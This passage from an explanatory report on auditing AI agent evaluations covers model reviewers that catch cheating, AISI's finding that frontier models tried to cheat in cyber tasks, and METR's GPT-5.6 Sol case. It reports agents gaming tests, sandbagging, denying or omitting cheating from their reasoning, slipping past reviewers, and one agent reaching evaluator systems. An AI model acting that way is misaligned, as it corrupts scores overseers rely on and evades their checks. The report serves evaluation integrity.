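| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for any undeserved rise in the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for any undeserved rise in the score | 9 | 1 |
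| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing Llama's instructions reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The more capable Gemini model was better at telling cheating from failure, though the size of its advantage is uncertain because there were only 14 cases. The simple rules did best, but Kezendirane had written them for exactly these two tricks.

Kezendirane then tried a trick that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. An agent that has completed two of its four orders scores 50%. If it adds two unrelated orders and completes those, it has finished four out of six and its score rises to 67%. Gemini flagged none of the 30 scripted runs that used this trick. It usually described the extra orders correctly but didn't count them as manipulation, even with instructions to judge by the effect on the score. Llama flagged all 25 runs in the second batch, but its explanations described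 things that hadn't happened, so someone who checked only its labels would have wrongly thought that it understood the trick.

These are small models on an artificial task. Stronger reviewers may do better, but they still make many errors when they have to point to the exact place where an agent cheated. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserted shortcuts into transcripts and asked models to identify the commands responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of those commands, but only 55% of the commands it picked were right. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines these two percentages. A reviewer can flag the right run while citing the wrong command, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers catch a transcript that contains cheating. A person checking a flag may also need to read beyond the cited lines.

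### AISI's search for cheating

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents look for a hidden string within set rules. The study defines cheating as any action that breaks those rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. A model reviewer read the agents' reasoning and actions, and labelled both whole runs and single actions. AISI revised the reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how often it missed cheating.

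All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

AISI describes these rates as lower bounds because its reviewer may have missed cases. Its test examples can't rule this out, since they include only cheating that people had already noticed, and both people and the reviewer could miss an unfamiliar trick. But the rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are very rare, and AISI doesn't publish a false-alarm rate. With a specificity of 98%, false alarms would account for almost two percentage points of Mythos Preview's 7.8%.

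The rates count attempts, most of which may have achieved nothing. People at AISI also read transcripts before it publishes capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

### Admissions and written reasoning

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They didn't reliably admit to the cheating, and they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often presented it as allowed, though they may sometimes have honestly misunderstood the rules. Reviewers can use an admission to find the relevant action, but they still need to check the work when a model denies cheating.

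The models' written reasoning was unreliable evidence too. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much it writes for each action. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. A reviewer that relied on written reasoning would miss many cases, which supports OWE-Bench's practice of basing findings on the agent's actions.

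Reviewers may not need to see an agent's reasoning to find shortcuts. METR's reviewers detected them about as well without it, probably because a shortcut has to appear in the agent's code or commands. The reasoning was much more useful for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, since a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one. But METR had instructed a model to underperform in most of these examples, and it warns that the examples are often obvious. Reasoning may reveal less when a model sandbags without being told to.

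### Who checks the reviewer?

Evaluators who don't trust an automatic score may have similar reasons to distrust a language model that checks it. The reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent, especially if the same company trained both. Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. Using a third model to check the reviewer would raise the same problem.

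The catalogue study replies that its judge is anchored to human labels and doesn't replace them. Evaluators can measure a model reviewer's error rates on cases that people have labelled, and publish them, instead of assuming that the reviewer is accurate. Checking a flag is also easier than finding the problem. A person who would need hours to search a long transcript can often confirm in minutes that the model opened the answer file in message 212.

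This reply works only if the human labels are independent of the model. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the human labels towards that verdict. The reply is also weaker for questions of quality. When experts agree barely more often than chance, as they did on research proposals before discussion, matching one expert's labels doesn't show that a model is right.

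Other kinds of evidence can reveal mistakes that people and models share. Kezendirane's replay program undid the cheating and recalculated the score, without needing anyone to recognise the cheating. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the agent tried to reach AISI's own systems from outside. That set off a security alert, which didn't depend on anyone reading the transcript.

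The evaluator still has to check a model reviewer, but this takes less human work than reading every run, because only a sample needs trustworthy human labels. The main remaining risk is a kind of cheating that appears in none of the labelled cases. AISI warns that its current methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

### A machine check on human essay markers

Essay examiners have instead used a machine to check people's marking. The GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, includes an essay that examiners mark from 0 to 6. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes how the test uses e-rater, a program that scores essays.

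One person and e-rater each score the essay. If the two scores are close enough, the person's score stands. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. If those differ by more than a point, a third person reads it too. E-rater's score is used only to decide whether the essay needs a second human reader. For example, if the first examiner gives an essay 4, e-rater gives it 2 and the second examiner gives it 3, the candidate gets 3.5, the average of 4 and 3.

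Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested what happens when the machine's scores are wrong. They deliberately biased e-rater, as if its developers had trained it on essays from a weaker group of candidates. The biased scores sent more essays to a second person, which raised the need for extra readings by between 5% and 8% but also made the final marks agree more closely with marks from an all-human system.

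The result doesn't transfer directly to AI evaluation, because a person reads every GRE essay before the machine's score matters. In CAISI's tool, the models review transcripts first and people check what they flag, so a transcript that the models wrongly clear may never reach a person. The GRE check can also miss an error, but only if the examiner and e-rater make the same mistake.

Evaluators can still use disagreement to choose which cases people should review. Dubois and colleagues recommend doing this with model reviewers, keyword searches and fixed rules run alongside one another. On Kezendirane's unfamiliar trick, neither the Gemini nor the Llama reviewer was reliable by itself, but they disagreed about all 25 runs in the second batch, so a person would have reviewed every run.

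## How much inspection is needed, and what does it cost?

The best evidence against paying people to mark work comes from the Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary school students take to earn university credit. The exams combine multiple-choice questions, which a machine can mark, with written answers that examiners have to read. *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) analysed results in chemistry and United States history and found that the written answers added little information to the multiple-choice section. In chemistry, a minute of multiple choice gave more than twice as much information as a minute of writing.

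"Information" here is a statistical measure of how precisely a test estimates a student's ability. Doubling it cuts the standard error of the estimate by about 30%. *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* (Wainer and Thissen, 1993) compared multiple-choice and written questions at equal reliability, meaning that students would get equally consistent scores if they took another version of the test. Written questions needed 4 to 40 times as much testing time and cost hundreds to thousands of times as much to score.

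The formula for averaging several markers also applies to lengthening a test, and it shows how such large multiples can arise. Suppose an hour of multiple choice has a reliability of 0.90. To match it, students would have to answer written questions for four hours if one hour of those questions has a reliability of 0.69, and for 40 hours if one hour has a reliability of 0.18.

### Precision and shortcuts

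An exam board could reasonably drop the written answers if it cared only about precision, but a precise score can still be wrong about what a student can do. Benny's marks for decimal multiplication, for example, would have been perfectly consistent. A leaked answer key can even raise a test's reliability, because the students who have seen it do well on every question, which creates a large, stable gap between them and everyone else.

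The comparison also covers only one kind of inspection. Marking a written answer is product review, so the results provide little evidence about the value of reading an agent's transcript for signs that it looked up the solution.

They matter more to an evaluator who only wants to rank models. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that having a model read very long transcripts several times is expensive and the money might be better spent on more runs or tasks. They reply that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs, but they don't measure this.

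How much inspection is needed depends on whether random error or error from wrongly scored runs is larger. More runs reduce only random error. If an agent passes 60% of the time, 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points and 10,000 runs give about 0.5. But if the agent deserved to pass only 50% of the time, the score is 10 points too high in both cases. Beyond a certain number of runs, the evaluator learns more by checking whether passes were earned than by adding runs.

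### Hours spent on student programs

*Assessment Automation of Complex Student Programming Assignments* (Novak and Kermek, 2024) reports how much time teachers still spent on marking when software did part of it. In courses at the University of Zagreb, students built complete web applications, and the teachers logged their marking hours for one assignment over five years. They marked entirely by hand for the first two years, then wrote scripts to start each program and test what it did. A teacher still read the code and the documentation.

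| Year | Submissions | Writing scripts | Marking | Marking time per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 55 | none | 34 h | 37 min |
| 2019/20 | 61 | none | 36 h | 35 min |
| 2020/21 | 78 | 6.5 h | 15 h | 12 min |
| 2021/22 | 76 | 2 h | 13 h | 10 min |
| 2022/23 | 74 | 4 h | 15 h | 12 min |

The scripts saved about 24 minutes per submission in their first year, so they made up for the 6.5 hours spent writing them after about 16 submissions. Teachers can reuse scripts, whereas each new submission needs a new reading. METR makes the same point about benchmarks, whose tests can score any number of new systems without manual review of the results.

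Novak and Kermek tested their scripts on the work of five strong students before using them. They also let students query their marks, and report that no student was found to have lost points because of a fault in a script. This is good evidence against false failures but not against false passes, since students who passed undeservedly had no reason to complain.

*Improving Coding Assignments with Partial Auto-Grading and Immediate Feedback* (Della Vedova, 2026) reports a smaller saving in an artificial intelligence course at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Average marking time fell from about five minutes per problem to about three. With 353 submissions of three problems each, that saved around 35 hours. Part of the saving may have come from better submissions, because students could run some of the tests before submitting. The share of students who had to resubmit fell from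 15% to 5%. The assistants still opened each student's file, partly to check that nobody was bypassing the tests.

In both courses, people read every submission, and automation made each reading shorter.

### Hours and model costs in AI evaluation

AI evaluators rarely publish how many hours they spend reviewing transcripts, but the length of the transcripts gives a rough idea. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's analysis of 6,390 runs, reports that many transcripts had more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading 10,000 words takes 40 minutes. If all 6,390 transcripts were that long, one person would need about 4,300 hours to read them, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work.

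Expert judgement adds to the cost. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR paid maintainers by the hour to review AI-written repairs, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The tasks were small, with the official fixes in the sample changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier study.

Model reviewers are far cheaper than human reviewers. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate that a trained person needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice agent on eight qualities. Three people would therefore need about 35 hours to score 100 conversations. By the same estimate, two models can score them for a few dollars.

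The paper estimates about a hundredfold difference, even if people still judge two disputed qualities in every conversation and spot-check 10% of the rest. That seems too optimistic. If three people still judge those two qualities, they will spend 25 hours just listening to the conversations, so replacing them on the other six of the eight qualities doesn't save three quarters of their time.

Reading a transcript also costs less than producing it. An agent usually sends its whole transcript so far to the model at every step. Models process text in short pieces called tokens. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 5 million tokens in total. A reviewer reads the finished transcript of 100,000 tokens once, which is 2% of that total, and three reviewers read 6%. The saving in money is usually smaller, because developers often charge less for text that the model has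 already processed. Kirgis and colleagues add that writing a good rubric takes several rounds of reading, but this is still far fewer readings than during the run, when the model rereads the transcript at every step.

Evaluators can therefore often afford to have a model read every transcript. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on several benchmarks, used GPT-5 to read 2,184 transcripts. People then need to check only a sample of the model's labels.

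### Correcting a score from a sample

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a set of tasks, and the grader passes 600 and fails 400. The evaluator picks 100 passes and 40 failures at random for people to review. The reviewers reject 20 of the passes as unearned and overturn 2 of the failures because the work was sound.

| | All runs | Reviewed | Judged successful | Estimated successes among all runs |
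|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 600 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 480 |
| Failures | 400 | 40 | 2 (5%) | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | | 500 |

The corrected success rate is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. As a formula,

θ = W₁a + W₂b

Here W₁ and W₂ are the shares of runs that passed and failed (0.6 and 0.4), a is the share of reviewed passes that the reviewers upheld (0.8), and b is the share of reviewed failures that they overturned (0.05). The weights matter because the evaluator reviewed a larger share of the passes than of the failures. Dividing the 82 successes by the 140 reviewed runs would wrongly give 59%.

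The standard error is approximately

√[θ(1 − θ)/N + W₁²(1/n₁ − 1/N₁)a(1 − a) + W₂²(1/n₂ − 1/N₂)b(1 − b)]

N is the total number of runs, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of passes and failures, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers reviewed. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if people reviewed every run, because 1,000 runs are only a sample of what the agent might do. The other two terms come from reviewing only some of the passes and failures, and disappear if people review them all. In the example, the three terms are 0.00025, 0.00048 and 0.00017, and the standard error is 3.0 percentage points. The true rate is probably between about 44% and 56%, so the grader's 60% is too high.

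At 40 minutes each, the 140 reviews would take about 93 hours, compared with 667 hours for all 1,000 runs. If the evaluator ignored the grader's results and picked runs at random from the whole collection, they would need about 277 reviews to get the same precision.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) develops this approach for cases where a model rates every item and people rate a random subset, a design statisticians call two-stage sampling. Kim uses the human ratings in the final estimate, so the estimate remains valid even if the model is a poor judge, though a poor judge saves little human work. Many evaluators instead collect human ratings only to show that a model agrees with them, then report the model's ratings alone.

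How many human reviews the model saves depends on R², the squared correlation between its ratings and the human ones. An R² of 0 means that the model's ratings don't help predict the human ones, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. An evaluator who would need n human reviews without the model still needs at least n(1 − R²) with it, however many items the model rates. If n is 200 and R² is 0.7, that minimum is 60. Kim calculates that 65 human reviews are enough in this case if the model rates 2,000 items, so having it rate more could save at most five more reviews.

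*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a model judge if R² is below 0.2. At that level, the judge could reduce the number of human reviews needed by at most a fifth.

### Dividing the reviews

The evaluator in the example reviewed more passes than failures because there were more of them and the reviewers' verdicts on them varied more. For the smallest standard error, the reviews should be divided in the ratio

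n₁ : n₂ = W₁√[a(1 − a)/c₁] : W₂√[b(1 − b)/c₂]

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of reviewing a pass and a failure. If the costs are equal, the ratio is 0.24 to 0.087, and the best division of 140 reviews is 103 passes and 37 failures, close to the 100 and 40 in the example. If a failure takes four times as long to review, its side of the ratio halves, so the evaluator should review about 5.5 passes for every failure.

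An evaluator has to estimate a and b from a small pilot. But if the reviewers happen to uphold every failure in the pilot, the estimate of b is 0, and an evaluator following the formula would review no more failures. Each group therefore needs a minimum number of reviews. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels per condition.

The exact division of reviews usually matters little. Reviewing 70 passes and 70 failures would raise the standard error in the example from 3.0 to only 3.3 points. Kim finds the same when a model judges some kinds of item better than others. Adjusting the number of human reviews to the model's accuracy on each kind saves up to 12.9% of reviews when R² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. But a badly chosen division can require many more reviews. In one of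 Kim's examples with two groups of 500 items, the best division requires 94 human reviews, while one that concentrates on the group the model judges well requires 195.

Dividing labels well can also help when people measure a model reviewer's accuracy. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for the numbers of clean transcripts (m₀) and transcripts with cheating (m₁) to label:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

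For the reviewer that flagged 3.76% of 1,000 transcripts, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the rule gives a ratio of about 11 clean transcripts to each one with cheating. The rule is meant for very accurate reviewers, but about half of this reviewer's flags are false alarms, so the best ratio is closer to 23 to 1. With 150 labels, however, the two ratios give almost the same standard error.

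To compare two agents, an evaluator should have people review the same tasks for both. Otherwise one agent's sample may happen to contain more tasks with loopholes, and the difference between the corrected scores will partly reflect that.

### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Dubois and colleagues used 25% of their transcripts to check their refusal reviewer, and list the right sample size as an open question. The precision of an estimated rate depends much more on the number of transcripts reviewed than on the percentage. If 80% of passes are sound, reviewing 100 out of 600 estimates that share with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and reviewing 100 out of 60,000 gives 4.0. A quarter of the larger collection would be 15,000 transcripts, far more than most evaluators need.

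An estimate based on only a few overturned failures is imprecise. In the worked example, the reviewers overturned 2 of 40 failures, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Overturned failures might add between a fraction of a point and almost 7 points to the success rate. If that range matters for the decision, the evaluator should review more failures than the number the formula gives.

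The standard error also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how errors in human labels carry over into the corrected result. Suppose the reviewers in the example wrongly reject one sound pass in ten and make no other mistakes. Then about 89% of the passes were sound, not 80%, and the true success rate is about 55% instead of 50%. Reviewing more runs with the same reviewers wouldn't reduce this error.

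### Random and targeted samples

A random sample lets an evaluator estimate how common something is. An evaluator who wants to find as many cases as possible should look where they are likely to be. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading:

- successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may have used a shortcut;
- runs that hit a limit or a tool error, which may reveal a fault in the test;
- tasks on which repeated attempts had very different results;
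- runs by a model that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

Kratzke chose most of the Java programs to inspect in the same way.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that showing a behaviour occurs requires a different standard of proof from showing that it makes success more likely. To show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, an evaluator needs only a few confirmed cases. Such cases are rare and people can check each one, so the search should be broad enough to miss as few as possible. To show that a behaviour makes success more likely, the evaluator has to care equally about false alarms and missed cases, because either can distort the comparison. CAISI searched its old transcripts to find cases, so its rates are only lower bounds.

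An evaluator can combine the two kinds of sample if they record how likely each run was to be chosen. Suppose a model reviewer flags 100 of the 600 passes. People read all 100 and reject 80. They also read a random 50 of the 500 unflagged passes and reject 4, or 8%. At that rate, about 40 of the 500 are unearned, so the estimated total is 120 out of 600, or 20%.

Adding the two groups together would give 84 rejected passes out of 150, or 56%, which is too high because the evaluator deliberately chose suspicious runs. With proper weighting, the combined sample is about as precise as 150 passes chosen at random (a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 2.8 for the random sample). It also gives the evaluator 84 unearned passes to learn from when repairing the benchmark, whereas a random sample of 150 would find about 30.

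### When a sample contains no cheating

If people read 100 randomly chosen transcripts and find no cheating, the true rate could still be about 3%. When a share r of transcripts contains cheating, the chance that n random transcripts contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is often called the rule of three. With 100 transcripts the limit is 3%, with 300 it is 1%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%.

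| True rate of cheating | Chance that 100 random transcripts contain none | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of including a case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 74% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 37% | about 300 |
| 2.3% | 10% | about 130 |
| 5% | 0.6% | about 60 |

CAISI found cheating at a rate of 0.3% on Cybench, and METR's rate for GPT-5, which Gabor and colleagues cite, was 2.3%. A reviewer who read 100 random transcripts would probably see none of the cheating on Cybench, and would have about a one in ten chance of missing what METR found. CAISI recommends model-based tools partly because spot checks may miss such infrequent behaviour.

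The limit is higher if the reviewers overlook some cases. If they notice only half, finding nothing in 100 transcripts is compatible with a rate of about 6%. The rule also assumes that the transcripts are independent, but cases can cluster in a few tasks. In the K2-Horizon audit, all 24 flagged passes came from 10 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. A reviewer who read 100 transcripts from only five tasks could easily miss all ten, so a sample should cover as many tasks as possible.

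The same calculation applies to failures. If an agent fails all 40 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be about 7%, even if every failure was genuine.

### When to read everything

Full review makes sense when a benchmark has few tasks, because a fault in one can change the result. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on 20 very long software projects, and no agent passed more than 30% of the time. If each task counts equally, a loophole in one could add up to 5 points to a score, which is a lot when the best scores are this low. The researchers audited all 1,300 runs with the help of a model reviewer, which gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest work scored about 0. A first step towards an exploit, such as reading a solution file, scored about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scored 0.85 or more.

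Reading every successful transcript also makes sense when a claim depends on only a few successes. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems that no earlier model has solved, and solves three. A random sample of ten transcripts has a 73% chance of including none of the three. Reading those three takes less time than reading ten random ones, and if one of them copied a published answer, the number of valid solutions falls from three to two.

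High stakes can justify inspecting far more of the work. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* cautions that METR's evaluation doesn't establish that the model can reliably do 270 hours of human work. An evaluator who publishes a figure like that should know how each run behind it succeeded, because readers may take it as a measure of what the model can do at work.

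Which runs need full review depends on which mistake would do the most harm. For a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, that mistake is a false pass. For a safety evaluator who wants to conclude that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, it is a false failure, so people should read every failed attempt for refusals, broken tools and near misses.

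## How should scores and inspection be combined into one result?

After a review, an evaluator has two verdicts on the same run, one from the grader and one from the reviewers. They can turn these into a published result in four ways:

- count a run as a success only if it passed and the reviewers judged the work sound;
- give each verdict a weight and publish the weighted average;
- accept the grader's verdict unless the run looks suspicious, and let reviewers decide the suspicious cases;
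- publish the score and the reviewers' findings separately.

Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers who make no mistakes read every run. They find 120 unearned passes and 20 failures where the work was sound, so the agent really succeeded 500 times. Suppose also that a screening tool would have picked out 90 of the 120 unearned passes and 5 of the 20 wrongly failed runs.

| Rule | Calculation | Published result |
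|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Pass and sound work | (600 − 120) / 1,000 | 48% |
| Average, equal weights | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50% | 55% |
| Average, 80% grader and 20% review | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% | 58% |
| Review of suspicious runs only | (600 − 90 + 5) / 1,000 | 51.5% |
| Separate reports | none | 60% passed; reviewers accepted 80% of the passes and 5% of the failures |

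If reviewers were perfect, the evaluator could ignore the grader and publish 50%. But they make mistakes and rarely have time to read everything, so the right rule depends on which errors the evaluator can tolerate.

### Requiring both a pass and sound work

METR's maintainer study counted a repair only if it passed the tests and a maintainer would have accepted it. This rule protects well against false passes. If the grader and the reviewer each accept 20% of unsound work, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% gets past both. But their mistakes are sometimes related. For example, a memorised fix can satisfy the grader and look like honest work to the reviewer, in which case the second check adds no protection.

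The rule rejects more sound work than either check would alone. If the grader and the reviewer each wrongly and independently reject 10% of it, together they reject 19%. The rule also never corrects a false failure, which is why the table shows 48% and not 50%.

American bar examiners avoid separate pass marks for a related reason. Most states add together the scores from the exam's multiple-choice and written parts. In *Best Practices with Weighting Examination Components*, Case (2008) prefers this to a pass mark for each part because a decision based on one combined score is more reliable. A good candidate who is unlucky with the essay topics can make up for it elsewhere in the exam.

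That argument works when both parts measure abilities a lawyer needs. But a reviewer who checks an agent's transcript for a leaked answer is finding out whether the pass is evidence of ability at all. If it isn't, a high score can't make up for that.

### Weighted averages

Adding two scores assumes that strength in one can compensate for weakness in the other, but not that they measure the same thing. Benton (2018), in *Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection*, takes this point from an analysis by Kane and Case, whose example was university admission. A student with strong mathematics and weaker verbal skills may still do well at university.

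Copied answers violate this assumption. Suppose agent A copies the official fix on all 100 tasks, while agent B solves 70 honestly and fails the other 30 with poor work. With 80% of the weight on the grader and 20% on the review, A gets 80 points and B gets 70. With equal weights, A gets 50 and B still gets 70.

Averaging makes more sense when reviewers grade a quality that comes in degrees, such as how readable the code is. The evaluator then has to choose the weights, and test theory offers a formula for the effect on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test takers. For two scores rescaled to have the same spread, *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores* (He, 2009) gives

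r = (w₁²r₁ + w₂²r₂ + 2w₁w₂r₁₂) / (w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r₁₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. Take a test with a reliability of 0.9, a review with a reliability of 0.5, and a correlation of 0.5. With equal weights of 0.5,

r = (0.225 + 0.125 + 0.25) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

With 0.8 on the test and 0.2 on the review,

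r = (0.576 + 0.02 + 0.16) / (0.64 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.756 / 0.84 = 0.90

The test alone has a reliability of 0.90. Combining it with the review at the best possible weighting, about 90% on the test, raises this only to 0.91, so an evaluator who wants a more consistent score has almost no reason to add the review.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If reviewers know the test result and defer to it, or if a leaked answer misleads both the grader and the reviewers, the combined score is less reliable than the formula implies.

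### Reliability against validity

The reason to add a review is validity, because reviewers can judge things that the test doesn't measure. Suppose the evaluator cares only about the true quality of the work, and the review measures this quality without bias but imprecisely. In the example above, the review's correlation with true quality is √0.5, or 0.71. The test's is 0.5/√0.5, which is also 0.71. When the weights add up to 1, the combined score's correlation with true quality is

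0.71 / √(w₁² + w₂² + w₁w₂)

The evaluator might instead care equally about true quality and the ability the test measures. The last column of the table gives the correlation with that goal.

| Weight on the test | Reliability | Correlation with quality alone | Correlation with both, equally important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
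| 80% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The combined result is most reliable when the test gets 90% of the weight. An evaluator who cares only about quality should give the test 50%, even though it is far more reliable than the review. If reliability and quality matter equally, about 70% is best.

Kane and Case (2004), in *The Reliability and Validity of Weighted Composite Scores*, applied this kind of model to exams that combine an objective test with an essay. They set a target by deciding how important each part should be, then calculated how closely different weightings would follow it. Giving the more reliable score extra weight reduced random error, which improved validity up to a point. Beyond that point, the total increasingly left out what the other part was meant to measure. As Benton notes, they warned against choosing weights only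 to maximise reliability when the two scores measure distinct skills.

Case used this model to recommend giving the multiple-choice part of the bar exam at least half the weight. The multiple-choice part had a reliability of 0.90 and the written part 0.72, and the correlation between them was 0.60. At least half was best even for someone who considered the written part twice as important. This is a sound argument against giving a noisy review nearly all the weight. But the model's target is a judgement about what matters, and the model doesn't show whether candidates with higher totals became better lawyers.

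Advanced Placement exams show how much the two goals can differ. *Multivariate Generalizability Analyses of Mixed-Format Advanced Placement Exams* (Powers and Brennan, 2009) used 20,000 students for each of two exams to estimate reliability, meaning how consistent students' results would be if they faced different questions. Multiple choice counted for 60% of the points in biology and 50% in world history, but the total would have been most reliable if multiple choice had counted for 80 to 90%. In world history, adding the written answers lowered reliability from 0.88 for multiple choice alone to 0.83 for the total.

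Powers and Brennan studied only consistency, so these figures don't show that 80 to 90% would be a better weighting. They doubt that exam designers would reduce the written answers to less than 40%, whatever the gain in reliability. Only one person marked each answer, so the study couldn't separate the effect of a strict marker from that of a hard question.

Replacing one of the three world history essays with 50 more multiple-choice questions, while keeping each section at half the total, lowered reliability from 0.83 to 0.79, because half of the result then depended on two essays instead of three. An evaluator who gives human review half the weight therefore needs enough reviewed work to make that half reliable.

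Fine adjustments to the weights matter little when the parts measure nearly the same thing. Benton reweighted the questions in 515 Cambridge exams so that each exam would better predict students' results in their other exams, but the median correlation rose only from 0.777 to 0.778. Benton also points out that a question whose results agree perfectly with the rest of the test is redundant. Similarly, a reviewer who always agrees with the grader adds nothing to the result.

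### Reviewing only disputed scores

When people can't read every run, they can review only the ones that look wrong. METR does this in its own evaluations, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may contain cheating, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores.

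This rule assumes that the unflagged scores are right. In the opening example it gives 51.5%, which is close to the true 50%, but 30 unearned passes and 15 false failures remain, and their effects partly cancel. If the screening looks only for cheating, as it often does, nobody will correct the false failures. Inspecting a small random sample of unflagged runs gives an estimate of how many errors the screening misses.

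### Reporting the two separately

Reporting scores and inspection results separately preserves the most information. If readers know that 60% of runs passed, and that reviewers accepted 80% of the passes and 5% of the failures, they can work out that 48% of runs both passed and were accepted, that reviewers accepted 50% overall, or any weighted average. From an average of 55% alone, they can't tell whether the grader passed 60% and the reviewers accepted 50%, or the other way round.

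But separate reporting does not correct errors in the score. It also depends on readers looking at both numbers and knowing how to use them, and a news report or leaderboard may repeat only the 60%. Anyone deciding whether to release a model still needs a way to combine the evidence. Separate reporting works best when the evaluator also recommends a figure for a stated purpose or explains that no figure is good enough.

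### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had to do the latter in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, and the agent usually works much faster.

METR pays professionals to attempt its software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t, which can be written as

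P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 67% chance on a 4-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task.

METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR counted a model as cheating if it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

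METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The range is very wide. At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimated that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. Sol's estimate changed by a factor of about 24 depending only on how cheating was treated.

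It also changed how Sol ranked against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

### Why METR trusted none of the three numbers

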